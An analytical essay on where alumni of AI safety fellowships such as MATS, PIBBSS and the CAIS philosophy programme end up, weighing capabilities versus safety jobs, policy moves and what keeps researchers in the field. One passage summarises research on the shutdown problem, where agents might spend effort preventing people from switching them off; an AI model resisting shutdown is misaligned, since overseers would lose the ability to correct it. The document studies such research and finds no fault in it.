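Alumni who connect their home field with alignment also spend little time on alignment. If the four in the invented cohort of 20 each give it a tenth of their week, together they contribute the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time researcher. An evaluator can at least find out how much time they spend by asking them.

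Alumni's influence is harder to check than how they spend their time. A biologist may give an alignment researcher a useful idea over lunch, and neither may remember it a year later. Evaluators can look for citations by people with no connection to the programme, or for students who go on to alignment research, but both take years to appear and miss the influence of most conversations. Some alumni would also have connected their field with alignment without a fellowship, and this is probably more common now that AI risk is a popular subject.

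On balance a bridge seems worth counting, though not as one full recruit and only with evidence that somebody else could check.

### What became of the CAIS philosophers

A published list of fellows is a better starting point than a set of success stories because it includes people whose later careers nobody has advertised. CAIS has pages for 11 fellows of its 2023 philosophy programme, while its news list names 10. There may have been others. Harding, who was a doctoral student at Stanford, lists her fellowship on her CV as running from January to August 2023, so October 2026 is a little over three years after it ended.

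In the comments on *Announcing a Philosophy Fellowship for AI Safety*, an interested reader doubted whether they could take seven months off from a doctorate. The fellowship's length may be one reason why only two of the 11 fellows were doctoral students at the time. Ten of the 11 fellows' pages mention a doctoral place, a university post or a university job about to start, so counting "academia" as staying would have given a retention rate of about 90% on the first day.

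The exception was Robert Long, who had recently finished a doctorate at New York University. He is now executive director of Eleos AI, according to *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026), a list on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Eleos is a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could have wellbeing, or interests that matter morally. While still at CAIS, Long gave a talk, *Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Patienthood*, in which he reported on tests and procedures that a leading AI company had requested.

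Long's job is difficult to classify because most alumni figures cover work on severe risks from AI, whereas Eleos is mainly concerned with harm to AI systems. The two subjects overlap. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Long discussed a future in which AI systems are so well aligned that they are content to do what people ask, though he stressed that he was not predicting it. Doubtful cases go in the row less flattering to the programme, so his job is listed under "something else".

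Elliott Thornley is the clearest example of a recruit to alignment research. After the fellowship, he wrote on a forum, where he posts as EJT, that his work had so far mostly been about the moral importance of future generations and would mostly be about AI from then on. He returned to Oxford as a postdoc in 2023 and later moved to MIT.

Thornley works mainly on the shutdown problem. In his summary in Future of Life Institute's *Elliott Thornley*, he proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent can prefer one outcome to another when both end in shutdown at the same moment, but it has no preference between an earlier shutdown and a later one, so it has no reason to spend effort on preventing people from switching it off. Forethought's *Elliott Thornley* lists a more recent article, *Risk-Averse AIs*, which he wrote with the philosopher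 William MacAskill and published in June 2026. He works at a university, but he belongs under alignment research because the scheme classifies people by their main work.

The table sorts all 11 fellows by destination, using their own pages and those of institutions they have worked with, plus the Daily Nous list for Long. It omits destinations with no fellows. For the middle column, a biography that mentions continuing work on AI is enough. The last column includes only fellows with some output from that work since August 2023.

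| Destination | Accepting biographies | Requiring something to show |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 1 | 1 |
| Home field with continuing alignment work | 6 | 3 |
| Home field without it | 0 | 3 |
| Something else | 1 | 1 |
| Not traced | 3 | 3 |

Two of the three who pass the stricter test wrote a paper together nearly two years after the fellowship, and the third arranged a workshop at the University of Hong Kong for March 2024. Counting the workshop is a little generous, because CAIS announced it months before its planned date.

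For another three, the only supporting evidence is a biography. One is an associate professor whose research, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, "focuses on AI safety, epistemology, and philosophy of language". He has probably written on AI safety since 2023, and checking his publications might well move him up a row. Another is a postdoc whose AI papers on his university page date from his time at CAIS, so they are write-ups of work from that time. The last works mainly in moral and social philosophy, according to the MINT Lab, a research group he is affiliated with, and has been thinking about whether an AI system could have a conscience.

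One of the three untraced fellows has a later biography that mentions AI and the theory of rational choice but no current post. The other two were a doctoral student and an incoming postdoc in 2023, and this count includes no later information about either. An email to each would probably be enough to find out what they do now.

One of the 11 fellows (9%) stayed in alignment, if that means doing alignment research as their main work. Including those who continue alignment work in their home field raises the total to four (36%) or seven (64%), depending on the column. If all three untraced fellows also stayed, those two shares would rise to 64% and 91%. The programme wanted philosophers to stay in philosophy and take up AI safety, so the 9% is the least suitable measure of whether it worked.

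Even in the stricter column, only the entries for Long and Thornley rely on evidence from the past year. Enforcing the one-year rule would move six more fellows to "not traced", for a total of nine. Most university pages carry no date, so any count made from public pages alone is likely to have this problem.

In their joint paper, *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for defining AI safety broadly, as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems. They note that people in the field often use the term more narrowly, for instance by concentrating on catastrophes. By the broad definition, an alumnus who studied privacy or biased hiring software would have stayed in AI safety, but the scheme of destinations counts only work on severe risks and would class the same person as having returned to their home field. Long's work would probably remain outside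 AI safety even by the broad definition, because it concerns harm that people do to AI systems.

There is some evidence that the fellows' work reached other researchers. CAIS says they produced 18 original papers, and the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* collected drafts on the Alignment Forum for feedback. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from Oxford, cites drafts by two fellows in discussing which moral theory, if any, AI systems should follow. One had worked on training AI agents to obey absolute prohibitions, and the other on whether a system that followed a morality of duties and rules would be safe. However, Thornley had joined the same institute in 2023, so the citation isn't a sign of interest from strangers.

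Several fellows were already interested in AI before they arrived. Long had been thinking about AI consciousness since his doctorate, according to Roots of Progress' *Robert Long*, and had been a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Rutgers University says another fellow also turned towards AI and ethics in graduate school. Philosophers were entering the field by other routes too. Of the 13 people on the Daily Nous list, only Long was in the CAIS cohort. Thornley's subject changed most visibly among the fellows. The programme may well have caused that change, but he might have come to the subject anyway at the institute he joined next, which was itself taking up questions about AI.

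## Alumni who move into AI companies or policy

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier companies, meaning they train some of the most powerful AI systems. Each employs some people to make its models more capable and others to make them safe, so knowing that an alumnus joined one of them isn't enough to tell whether they stayed in alignment research or moved to capabilities work.

### Jobs that are partly safety and partly capabilities

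Three alumni from the cohorts that MATS surveyed in 2024 described their work as AI capabilities work. According to the job descriptions MATS published, one was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and another worked on "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". The third worked at an incubator run by Entrepreneur First, on start-ups meant to improve AI safety.

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Most of its general ability comes from this stage, so the first alumnus was probably doing capabilities work, though someone on a pretraining team could also spend their time removing texts about weapons from the collection. The second belongs under capabilities in the scheme of destinations unless alignment takes up more than half of their time. The third seems to be doing AI safety work, despite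 the answer they chose. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists someone at the same incubator among alumni it describes as working to reduce risks from frontier AI.

Some research advances both safety and capabilities by design. In the 2026 Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd of MATS described the plan that he thinks receives most of the field's resources. Researchers would build an AI system that speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research, then hand much of the alignment work over to it. Such a system must be good at writing code and running experiments, skills that capabilities teams also want. Someone who joined a company to improve safety may therefore make its next model stronger by building this system.

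An unsigned analysis of the 2025 MATS alumni survey reports that 94% of the 18 respondents from one cohort were at an AI safety organisation and 100% were at a frontier lab, but it defines neither term. Nearly all of them must have been counted in both categories, so neither percentage can be used as a placement rate.

### Figures for capabilities work

MATS first reported that five respondents to its 2024 survey (7%) worked on AI capabilities. Two of them were outside the group MATS was studying because they had not completed the programme before winter 2023–24. Another two first answered in September 2024, after the data cutoff. That left one person out of 72, or 1.4%.

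Adding the two late answers back would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS warned against this because several other alumni had also answered late, and including only those who worked on capabilities would inflate the share. The objection is sound, but 1.4% is probably too low. Three of the roughly 157 alumni in the four cohorts are known to have chosen capabilities work, so the share for the whole group is at least about 1.9%.

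It is also unclear which of the three people accounts for the 1.4%. If it is the person at the incubator, the survey's figure for capabilities work would be zero under the scheme of destinations. By the method used earlier for small cohorts, one person in 72 is consistent with an underlying rate from below 1% to about 7%, before allowing for the 85 alumni who didn't answer.

Christopher Clay reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni from nine fellowships. When a reader asked how many worked for frontier companies, he estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, not counting those who were explicitly on safety teams. This figure may overstate how many alumni do capabilities work, because it includes any lawyers, recruiters and policy staff, as well as safety researchers whose profiles don't name their team. It may also understate the number, because it leaves out capabilities work at smaller companies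 and universities. Nobody has measured either error. Three of the fellowships, which account for 192 of the profiles, mainly train people for AI governance. If none of the 30 came from those three, the share among alumni of the other six would be 6.6%.

Michael Dickens cited a higher figure in August 2025, in a comment on a grantmaker's post, *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* (Hazell, 2025). In the data he cited, 80% of MATS alumni worked in AI safety, 10% worked on capabilities and 27% worked at AI companies. If these figures are right, at least 17% of alumni worked at AI companies on something other than capabilities. MATS does not seem to have published the data, but a commenter on a 2026 post, who called MATS's alumni "our alumni", gave the same ratio of eight safety jobs to one in capabilities.

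MATS's calls for applicants include the 80% figure but not the share of alumni working on capabilities. The 10% figure in those calls is the share who have co-founded AI safety start-ups.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4%, MATS survey | One of 72 respondents, by their own description | 85 alumni who didn't answer, and two who chose capabilities after the data closed |
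| 4.5%, Clay | About 30 of 647 people, at frontier companies but not on safety teams | Capabilities work for other employers, and alumni who don't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn |
| 10%, quoted by Dickens | MATS alumni in capabilities work | The definition, the date and the number of alumni not traced |

None of these figures is broken down by home field, so they can't be used to calculate a rate for alumni of cross-disciplinary programmes. Even with a breakdown, Clay's data would be too small to produce one, since it includes only 31 PIBBSS fellows. A rate of 4.5% would mean one or two people among them, with about a one in four chance of finding none. The rate probably also differs between disciplines, since pretraining teams have more use for physicists than for law professors.

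### The dispute over feeding capabilities work

Critics worry that the fellowships supply AI companies with talented people who help build more powerful systems sooner. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, commented on Hazell's post that recruiting for Anthropic is bad and that the return on such programmes might be negative. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* asked whether the central examples of AI safety founders weren't the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. On this view, a single founder can matter more than hundreds of employees, so the harm doesn't depend on how many alumni take capabilities jobs.

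The same argument came up in the comments on Bergal (2026), *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. Bergal works for the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, on a team that gave away over $150 million in 2025 and funds MATS. She replied that anyone who blames AI safety recruitment for the frontier companies should also credit it with the wider movement concerned about catastrophic risks. Without that movement, she thought, the world would face the same technology with less understanding of its dangers. She also expected recruitment to speed up AI less in future, because so much money and interest now come from elsewhere.

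Another commenter doubted that all the jobs counted as safety belong in that category. Some alignment methods keep today's models under control but don't solve alignment for much more powerful ones. If these methods mainly allow companies to release stronger models sooner, some of the people in the 80% are also contributing to capabilities.

The defenders' best-known argument is that MATS can improve the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers even if many of its alumni go into capabilities work. A commenter on Bergal's post illustrated this with made-up numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS sends 500 people into each field, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter considered an even split very pessimistic.

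The calculation assumes that one person counts the same whichever side they join. Suppose instead that each alumnus in capabilities does as much as *w* average capabilities researchers, and each one in safety as much as *v* average safety researchers. After an even split the ratio is

(10,000 + 500*w*) ÷ (1,000 + 500*v*)

This is still 10:1 if *w* is ten times *v*, and worse if *w* is larger. A beginner in safety might do half as much as the average safety researcher, in which case the ratio is worse than 10:1 once *w* exceeds five. That is quite possible for someone on the pretraining team of a leading company. In its 2023 answer to critics, MATS argued that most capabilities researchers do pointless work, such as image generation. If so, the average is low, and an alumnus at a frontier company could easily contribute as much as several average researchers.

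The argument is much harder to overturn when eight alumni work in safety for each one in capabilities. Even if the newcomers to safety did only half as much as the average researcher, each recruit to capabilities would have to do as much as 40 average researchers to keep the ratio of safety to capabilities work from improving.

However, the ratio may be the wrong measure. In the same example, a programme that sent 100 people into safety and 900 into capabilities would still improve the ratio slightly, from 10:1 to 9.9:1. This would reassure few critics, because they care about how soon dangerous systems arrive, and those 900 people would bring the date forward. For them, the test is whether eight safety researchers do more good than one capabilities researcher does harm.

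In 2023, MATS estimated that one additional scholar in safety was worth 5–10 median capabilities researchers. In 2026, the commenter who wrote of "our alumni" thought the right figure was closer to 100, though 10 wouldn't be crazy. Neither estimate includes a calculation, and both come from people connected with the programme.

In 2023, MATS also thought it "very unlikely" that it produced even one to five median capabilities researchers per cohort. If the 10% quoted by Dickens applied to all 446 fellows from its first nine cohorts, that would be about 45 people, or five per cohort.

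MATS argued that its median scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and that most would have ended up working in AI anyway. This is the defence that applies least well to cross-disciplinary programmes, because a neuroscientist is less likely to have ended up in AI without a fellowship. These programmes may send fewer people into capabilities work than MATS does, but a larger share of those they send could be there because of the fellowship.

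MATS also tried to deter people who mainly wanted a career in AI. It paid less than an industry internship, expected applicants to know the basics of AI safety, and advertised mostly in places where people already concerned about AI risk would see it. A programme recruiting biologists who have never thought about AI risk can't rely on where it advertises to screen applicants in this way.

### Policy destinations

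Public evidence that researchers from other disciplines move into policy consists mostly of names that programmes choose to publicise. ERA, which has supported more than 200 fellows, lists 27 of them with their employers. Three are at Britain's AI Security Institute and one is at its American counterpart, together about 2% of all ERA fellows. Ten more are at organisations that study policy, governance or law, including the think tanks RAND and the Center for Strategic and International Studies. None is at an international body. The list doesn't include the fellows' original disciplines.

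Claire Dennis, an ERA alumna, had a master's degree in public affairs from Princeton and had worked on climate change and AI policy. During her fellowship in 2023, she co-wrote a report on the United Nations' possible role in governing AI. She then looked for opportunities with the UN and the US government, became a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. The alumni list on the page that describes her career still places her at the Centre. Her case shows that someone can work for a large AI company without working on safety research or capabilities.

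PIBBSS has reported less about policy. It mentions the AI Security Institute as an employer of past fellows but doesn't say who they are or how many there are. As with frontier companies, knowing that someone works for the government isn't enough to tell what their job is. A physicist at the Institute may spend all day testing AI systems, and would then belong under "other AI safety work", not "policy". Gabriel Weil's work on liability is also relevant to policy, but he does it at a law school.

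Some fellows leave technical research for policy. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey already worked on AI policy in the US government and wanted to continue. Another was thinking of moving into governance because so few people there had technical knowledge.

### Whether policy counts as retention

A fellow who becomes a policy adviser has left alignment research but still works in AI safety if the job concerns severe risks. A programme for technical research can report the share of alumni who remain in each field, and should say how much of the difference comes from moves into policy.

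Whether a policy job counts as retention also depends on why the programme admitted the person. In its summer 2026 round, MATS had tracks in policy and strategy and in technical governance alongside its research tracks, so some of its fellows joined to prepare for policy jobs. PIBBSS recruits lawyers and political scientists for similar reasons. If a programme adds a policy track, its overall retention rate can stay at 80% while the share who remain in technical research falls. Reporting a separate rate for each track would show this.

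Employers want people with this training. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and then included "direct policy embedding" in its advice to organisations that train people for AI safety. This demand is a reason to count these moves as successes for the field, though the employers who want more policy staff are not necessarily the funders who paid for a research fellowship.

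People disagree about whether getting the job is enough. Commenters on Hazell's post discussed the Horizon Institute, an American organisation that places people in policy posts. One, who had also recommended donating to Horizon, thought the best measure was where participants end up soon afterwards, together with a judgement of how good they are. He admitted that little of the information behind such a judgement can be shared. Dickens accepted that Horizon's fellows were talented and got important positions, but he wasn't sure they would use the positions to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and he wanted to look at what they had published.

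Publications are a poor test of whether someone in government has stayed in the field, because a civil servant may spend a year on a draft law that doesn't carry their name. Their answers to the follow-up email described earlier may be the only evidence available, and a programme that counts them as having stayed should mark the entry as self-reported.

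## What keeps alumni in alignment research and what sends them away

Neither PIBBSS nor MATS seems to have published a comparison of the alumni who stayed in alignment research with those who left, and nobody has measured how much factors such as a grant, a job or a good mentor change a fellow's chance of staying. Organisers have views on what matters, alumni have reported what they valued or lacked, and employers have told MATS whom they want to hire. The table lists the factors in the order they come up for a programme.

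| Factor | Stage | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research experience | Admission | Believed by organisers, and employers ask for it |
| Ties to an academic career | Admission | Believed by organisers, and a few alumni mention them |
| A shared office | During the programme | Reported by alumni and believed by organisers |
| Written project reports | During the programme | Believed by organisers |
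| A research result | During the programme | Believed by organisers, and one alumnus credits a paper with leading to a job |
| Money | Afterwards | Reported by alumni |
| A post | Afterwards | Reported by alumni and employers |
| Colleagues | Afterwards | Reported by alumni |

### At admission

PIBBSS prefers fellows with research experience, based on its organisers' impression of a single cohort. Employers' later comments are compatible with that preference. In late 2025 they told MATS that they had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they mostly hired researchers who could work alone, which favours someone who has run her own studies for five years. But they also wanted people who could contribute right away, and five years in a biology laboratory don't prove that someone can.

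After the first summer, PIBBSS also considered pairing fellows with junior AI researchers, mainly to save mentors' time. This might help a biologist more than another hour with a senior mentor, because a junior researcher can sit down with her and fix the code.

PIBBSS used the term "conflicting incentive landscapes" for the academic and professional obligations that competed with its fellowship in 2022. It only suspected that academic incentives caused the shortage of quick posts. When a postdoc saves her results for a journal paper, alignment researchers see them months later than they would in a forum post, and she gets less of their criticism while she can still use it.

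MATS alumni describe academic ties that can draw people away from alignment research or fund several more years of it. One told MATS that leaving to work on something unrelated to their thesis had slightly affected relations with their supervisor. Another was back at Imperial College, trying to turn an idea from the programme into a doctoral project. A third planned to pause a doctorate for a job at Anthropic.

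Admitting fewer people with such ties, as PIBBSS resolved to do, may exclude those best placed to connect the two communities. A programme could instead ask applicants, before the summer, whether their supervisor would accept the project as a thesis chapter, and then choose a topic that both communities would want to read about. Publishing the work could still be difficult. Clem von Stengel, who led the 2024 fellowship, commented under Kidd's post that the field lacks a venue mainly for basic research of this kind. Fellows who need papers must fit their work to a journal or conference with other priorities.

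It is hard to select for both experience and weak ties to a home department, because both depend on seniority. A professor has plenty of experience but also the strongest reason to return, while a recent graduate has little experience and little reason to return. PIBBSS's move towards more senior fellows may have improved the research while making fellows more likely to go back to their departments.

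### During the three months

Fellows and organisers both praise sharing an office. The organisers Nora and Dusan thought that being together in Prague had significantly helped the 2023 fellows' research and motivation. One fellow wrote most of a paper of more than 70 pages there in about six weeks. A 2024 fellow told PIBBSS that working at LISA, the London AI safety office that hosted the cohort, was better than working at home or in an office where nobody did alignment.

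These comments are about productivity and enjoyment during the programme, and they don't show that an office makes people stay. Sharing an office doesn't guarantee a close group either. After the 2024 programme, PIBBSS listed cohesion among the fellows as something to improve, although they had been able to share an office for three months. That programme also had no closing retreat. PIBBSS plans to have both a closing retreat and a shared workspace in Cape Town.

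The evidence for written project reports is weaker. Nora and Dusan believed that the three reports each fellow wrote in 2023 had increased the amount and quality of work that outsiders could read. None of the fellows' replies they published mentions the reports. At MATS, one alumnus complained that a research proposal and a five-minute talk had taken quite a bit of time away from research. Reports probably help most when fellows can reuse them, for example by turning the last one into a grant application.

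Of the factors that keep alumni in alignment, PIBBSS has thought most about producing a research result. After 2022 it argued that focusing on research output is a healthy way to change careers, even for a programme that mainly values the career change, because the change comes as a side effect. This is plausible, since a neuroscientist who finds something new in a language model learns that her skills apply there, gives her mentor a reason to keep working with her, and has work to show an employer. One MATS alumnus said that the skills and the workshop paper from the programme had led directly to a job in alignment.

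But the relationship could also run the other way, since fellows who have already decided to stay may work harder on the project and finish the paper afterwards, while those who are leaving abandon it. A programme could partly separate these explanations by asking fellows about their plans in the first and last weeks, having an outsider rate each project on the last day, and comparing careers a year later. If 25 of PIBBSS's first 50 fellows had a good result and about half of all fellows stayed, the retention rates of fellows with and without good results would have to differ by about 28 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

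A project can also give someone a good reason to leave. If a fellow spends the summer finding out that her field's methods don't work on neural networks, it makes sense for her to return to that field. If she writes up what she found, she also saves other people the trouble of trying.

### After the stipend stops

PIBBSS reported that fellows and mentors had suggested improvements in 2024, including more structured support after the fellowship, which it planned to provide in 2025. It did not say how many people had asked for this, or whether they wanted money, introductions or something else. The call for the Cape Town round mentions no support after the programme ends in February 2027.

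In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 46% said they would benefit from more connections to research collaborators and 39% from job recommendations. If both are shares of all 72 respondents, they amount to about 33 and 28 people. Only 16 respondents were not doing alignment research, so at least 17 of those who wanted collaborators and at least 12 of those who wanted job recommendations were still in the field. Both needs are therefore common among people who stay, and the survey can't show whether they are more common among those who leave.

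How long funding lasts seems to matter more than the monthly amount. MATS paid $4,800 a month in summer 2023, and its alumni have often said they would have come for less. But one respondent who had tried living on short-term grants found them "too stressful". A few months of low pay can be an adventure for researchers with a post to return to, but living on six-month grants means applying for the next one soon after each one starts. A postdoc from biology may be able to get a two-year contract in her own field instead.

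Even successful founders have had to wait for money. When Adam Shai was starting Simplex, he wrote on the funding site Manifund that he had $30,000 in speculative grants committed and would not hear about a larger application until the end of September. A programme could reduce such gaps by deciding on follow-on grants a month before the fellowship ends, and by helping fellows apply for outside funding while they still have a stipend.

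Finding a post is hard for reasons a fellow can do little about. AI safety organisations lack the capacity to supervise someone who turns out to need a lot of help, so they rely on references from people whose judgement they already trust. MATS reports that these organisations get little from ordinary academic references, since every professor calls their students brilliant. This puts a philosopher with glowing letters from three philosophers at a disadvantage. Her most useful reference is her alignment mentor, who has worked with her for only three months, and employers said that this is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision.

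They suggested several remedies, including a standard evaluation for every mentor to fill in, covering judgement about what to research, speed, communication and independence. They also suggested a four-week work trial, which would let an organisation see four or five times as many candidates, though the candidates would produce less research. Both are cheap compared with a fellowship. The standard evaluation is probably better for recruits from other disciplines, because it gives them a reference that employers can compare with others.

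Employers hiring for policy jobs wanted people who knew how government works, preferably from having worked in it. Lawyers and political scientists may have an advantage over machine-learning researchers here, and a placement in a government office could help them more than another research project. This finding is less reliable, however, because MATS interviewed fewer people in governance than in technical work.

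Alumni mention colleagues more often than money in their comments. In the 2024 survey, 82% of MATS alumni called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. About 63% had met a research collaborator there, while 15% had made none of the kinds of connection MATS asked about. In the most direct statement about what kept an alumnus in the field, one described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and doubted that they would be as committed to a career in the field without the people they had met.

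The same may be true of more senior people. Fernando Rosas, who studies complex systems, told PIBBSS that he did not know how to enter AI safety until he attended one of its retreats and met researchers trying to understand how deep learning works. On its home page, PrincInt quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who credits the fellowship with giving him time, encouragement and support. Both men were speaking for the organisation's publicity, and neither was asked what would have happened otherwise. Still, a retreat is an inexpensive way for a programme to stay in touch with someone in a university department.

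Alumni can also stay in contact with the field without being given a job in it. Weil joined the PIBBSS board, and alumni help assess applications for the fellowship. He is also a non-resident senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, a role he holds alongside his post at Touro. One MATS alumnus became a member of the LISA office after the programme and met people from many organisations there. Such arrangements especially suit people who return to their home field, since they may have nobody nearby who works on alignment.

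### Remarks by people who were drifting away

In the MATS and PIBBSS reports, the closest thing to accounts of leaving is a few anonymous answers to the MATS survey. One respondent found short grants too stressful and had been applying for years to AI safety positions compatible with their constraints. They had also begun to doubt that they would add much by getting one, thinking somebody else would do the job as well. The answer doesn't show which of these problems did most to push them away, or whether they have left.

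Another alumnus described MATS as slightly negative overall. It had made them feel that they had no place in the AI safety community and had slowed their interest and involvement. They wondered whether this was a useful discovery, and did not put all the blame on the programme. More money or a longer contract might not have kept them.

A mismatch of this kind may be more common among people from other disciplines. Von Stengel argued that good basic research needs the better parts of both academic and technology culture, and that some of the places that do it best have beliefs that fit poorly with effective altruism, the movement that much of AI safety grew out of. Von Stengel named no fellow who had left for this reason, but a physicist who enjoys learning theory for its own sake may not feel at home among colleagues who judge every project by its effect on the risk of catastrophe.

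These remarks come from people who were still willing to answer a survey, and MATS chose which ones to print. A programme could learn more about why people leave by adding a question to the follow-up described earlier, asking alumni what most influenced their choice of work since the fellowship and what would have changed it. Those who stayed need to answer too, because if half of each group mentions insecure funding, it probably isn't what separates them from those who left.

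### Kidd's argument about Connectors

The most developed explanation of why some recruits find no place in the field comes from MATS. In MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), which Ryan Kidd co-wrote, it sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly, usually on a line of research that somebody else has set out. Amplifiers have enough technical knowledge to follow the research but are most useful for managing people and projects. Connectors join theory to experiment, and sometimes start a new line of research. (A Connector is not the same as a bridge, though one person can be both.)

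Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000 because he wanted a separate programme to support Connectors. He argued that if alignment turns out to be harder than expected, research that seems unlikely to succeed might be essential, and that Connectors are the people most likely to produce it. He thought training one ideally takes 12 to 24 months, but MATS at the time gave fellows ten weeks and an optional four-month extension. It also chose them to suit the plans of established mentors and mainly taught them to carry out research. Few employers were looking for Connectors either.

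The claim about employers has the better evidence. For the 2024 report, MATS interviewed 31 researchers, organisation leaders, funders and policy experts. Safety teams at the large AI companies mostly wanted experienced Iterators. Small organisations did too, because a Connector had usually founded them to pursue one idea and they needed help with that idea rather than new ones. Most would make an exception for an experienced Connector with a strong record. Funders of independent researchers also preferred proposals on a few established lines of work. Universities rated Connectors more highly than the companies and small organisations did.

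Kidd gave no source for the figure of 12 to 24 months. The report explains only that development is slow because people learn to reason well about AI safety through long discussions with experts, who have little time. It has no records of how long any particular Connector took.

If the argument is right, theorists who leave alignment research may still be interested in it. A physicist with an original idea has had three months of training when her fellowship ends, finds few employers who want her, and knows that a university might. An evaluator who saw only that she had returned to her department might wrongly conclude that she had never been committed. The argument applies much less to fellows such as Weil, whose work is not experimental, or to a biomedical researcher who moves into well-established interpretability work.

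There is a strong reason not to keep every aspiring Connector for two years, however. For many fellows, another 18 months might only postpone an unsuccessful job search. MATS found many more aspiring Connectors than organisations wanted to hire, and suspected that the field was attracting too many inexperienced ones. Good Connectors are also hard to identify in advance. The most widely accepted method was for several experts to talk with a candidate over a period of weeks, and one interviewee remarked that plenty of people with ideas don't have very good ones. The well-known Connectors are those who succeeded, so their careers don't show how often a long training period fails.

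Demand may be changing. In the interviews of late 2025, technical organisations still preferred Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI systems took over routine experiments. That change may come too late for fellows who finish in 2026 and need work immediately. Employers also expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. When a commenter asked how well its 2024 findings had held up, MATS called them directionally correct but said it had not formally checked. At about the same time, Kidd was asked on the podcast Into AI Safety for the easiest way to improve the field's recruiting, and he named Amplifiers.

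Kidd also thought in 2024 that the main funders had moved towards applied research. Open Philanthropy made three grants to PIBBSS in April 2025, so money was still available for training people from other disciplines, but the grants don't show whether a theorist who has finished training can get two years of funding to continue.

### The longer posts

PIBBSS, MATS and others now offer several positions that could give a Connector more time.

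| Route | Length | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS fellowship in Cape Town | About 3 months | None, since it begins in November 2026 |
| Research post at Principia in London | 6 months | None published, as far as is known |
| Affiliate post at PrincInt | 6 months, sometimes 12 | Simplex and several papers, but no list of where affiliates went |
| MATS with its current extension | Roughly 8–15 months | The general figure of 80%, which doesn't separate Connectors from others |
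| Postdoctoral post at the Fields Institute | 24 months | None published, as far as is known |

An affiliate post comes closest to what Kidd had in mind, at least on paper. When PIBBSS announced the posts, it hoped they would give promising researchers a long-term home. They lasted six months, with a possible extension to twelve, and paid $5,000 a month. PIBBSS would have considered a post successful if the affiliate joined or founded a research group, published useful results or won independent funding. Including the fellowship, a fellow who became an affiliate for the full year would have 15 months, which is within Kidd's range, while one who stayed only the first six months would have nine.

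Shai met the hardest of those conditions. Astera's *Adam Shai* lists him as co-lead of Simplex, and MATS describes him as leading its research and supervising fellows. He closely fits Kidd's description because he combined theory with experiment and then created an organisation instead of taking an existing job. But his ideas were already fairly mature when he arrived, so his case can't show that an affiliate post turns a beginner into a Connector within a year.

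The posts have also become more expensive and harder to get. PIBBSS once estimated that an additional affiliate would cost $35,000 for six months, and later about $50,000. Principles of Intelligence's *Affiliate Program*, in a March 2026 copy on an unrelated website, offers $6,000–10,000 a month and mentions permanent positions as an aim, but says the organisation is not actively enrolling affiliates. That spring, PrincInt advertised for a director to supervise fellows and affiliates, so it apparently hadn't given up the programme. It was also hiring research engineers and scientists in interpretability, some on temporary contracts to finish papers for NeurIPS. Those jobs seem to suit Iterators better than theorists with their own ideas.

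The Fields Institute posts give people the most time. Anyone who starts this autumn will finish in 2028. PrincInt advertised the posts at 70,000–90,000 Canadian dollars a year, with a deadline in January 2026 and mentors from both mathematics and AI safety. The pay is probably lower than an affiliate's after currency conversion, but nobody has to apply for a new grant after six months. A postdoc at a mathematics institute also counts in the home field, so it avoids much of the conflict between academic and alignment careers that PIBBSS worried about in 2022.

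*Research Fellow*, an advertisement with a February 2026 deadline, shows that some employers want theorists, though the job lasts six months. Principia planned to hire two or three people to develop mathematical models of learning and test them in experiments, which is a Connector's job.

The Cape Town round adds about 20 people a year to those who finish three months as Connectors and need somewhere to go, but it doesn't lengthen their training. If the summer rounds also have about 20, PrincInt will be training some 40 fellows a year. In January 2025, when it was supporting six affiliates, it said it would spend extra money on fellows before affiliates.

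At its rough prices that is a defensible choice. A year as an affiliate costs about $100,000, so three such years cost as much as ten additional fellows. Let E be the share of fellows whom a fellowship adds to the field, as in the earlier section on counterfactuals, and G the increase in a former fellow's chance of staying if he gets the extra year. The two uses of the money add the same number of people when

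10E = 3G

If the fellowship adds 15% of its fellows to the field, the extra year has to raise the chance of staying by 50 percentage points to match it. If the fellowship adds 35%, as in the invented programme for distant recruits, the extra year can't match it, because the chance of staying would have to rise by more than 100 percentage points.

The calculation counts everyone equally, which Kidd would dispute. If one in ten of the people given an extra year founded something like Simplex, the year might be the better investment even though it kept fewer people in the field. To find out, PrincInt could ask mentors on the last day to name the fellows who might become Connectors, then follow those who got a longer post and those who didn't. The Cape Town fellows finish in February 2027, so their first one-year results could arrive in early 2028.
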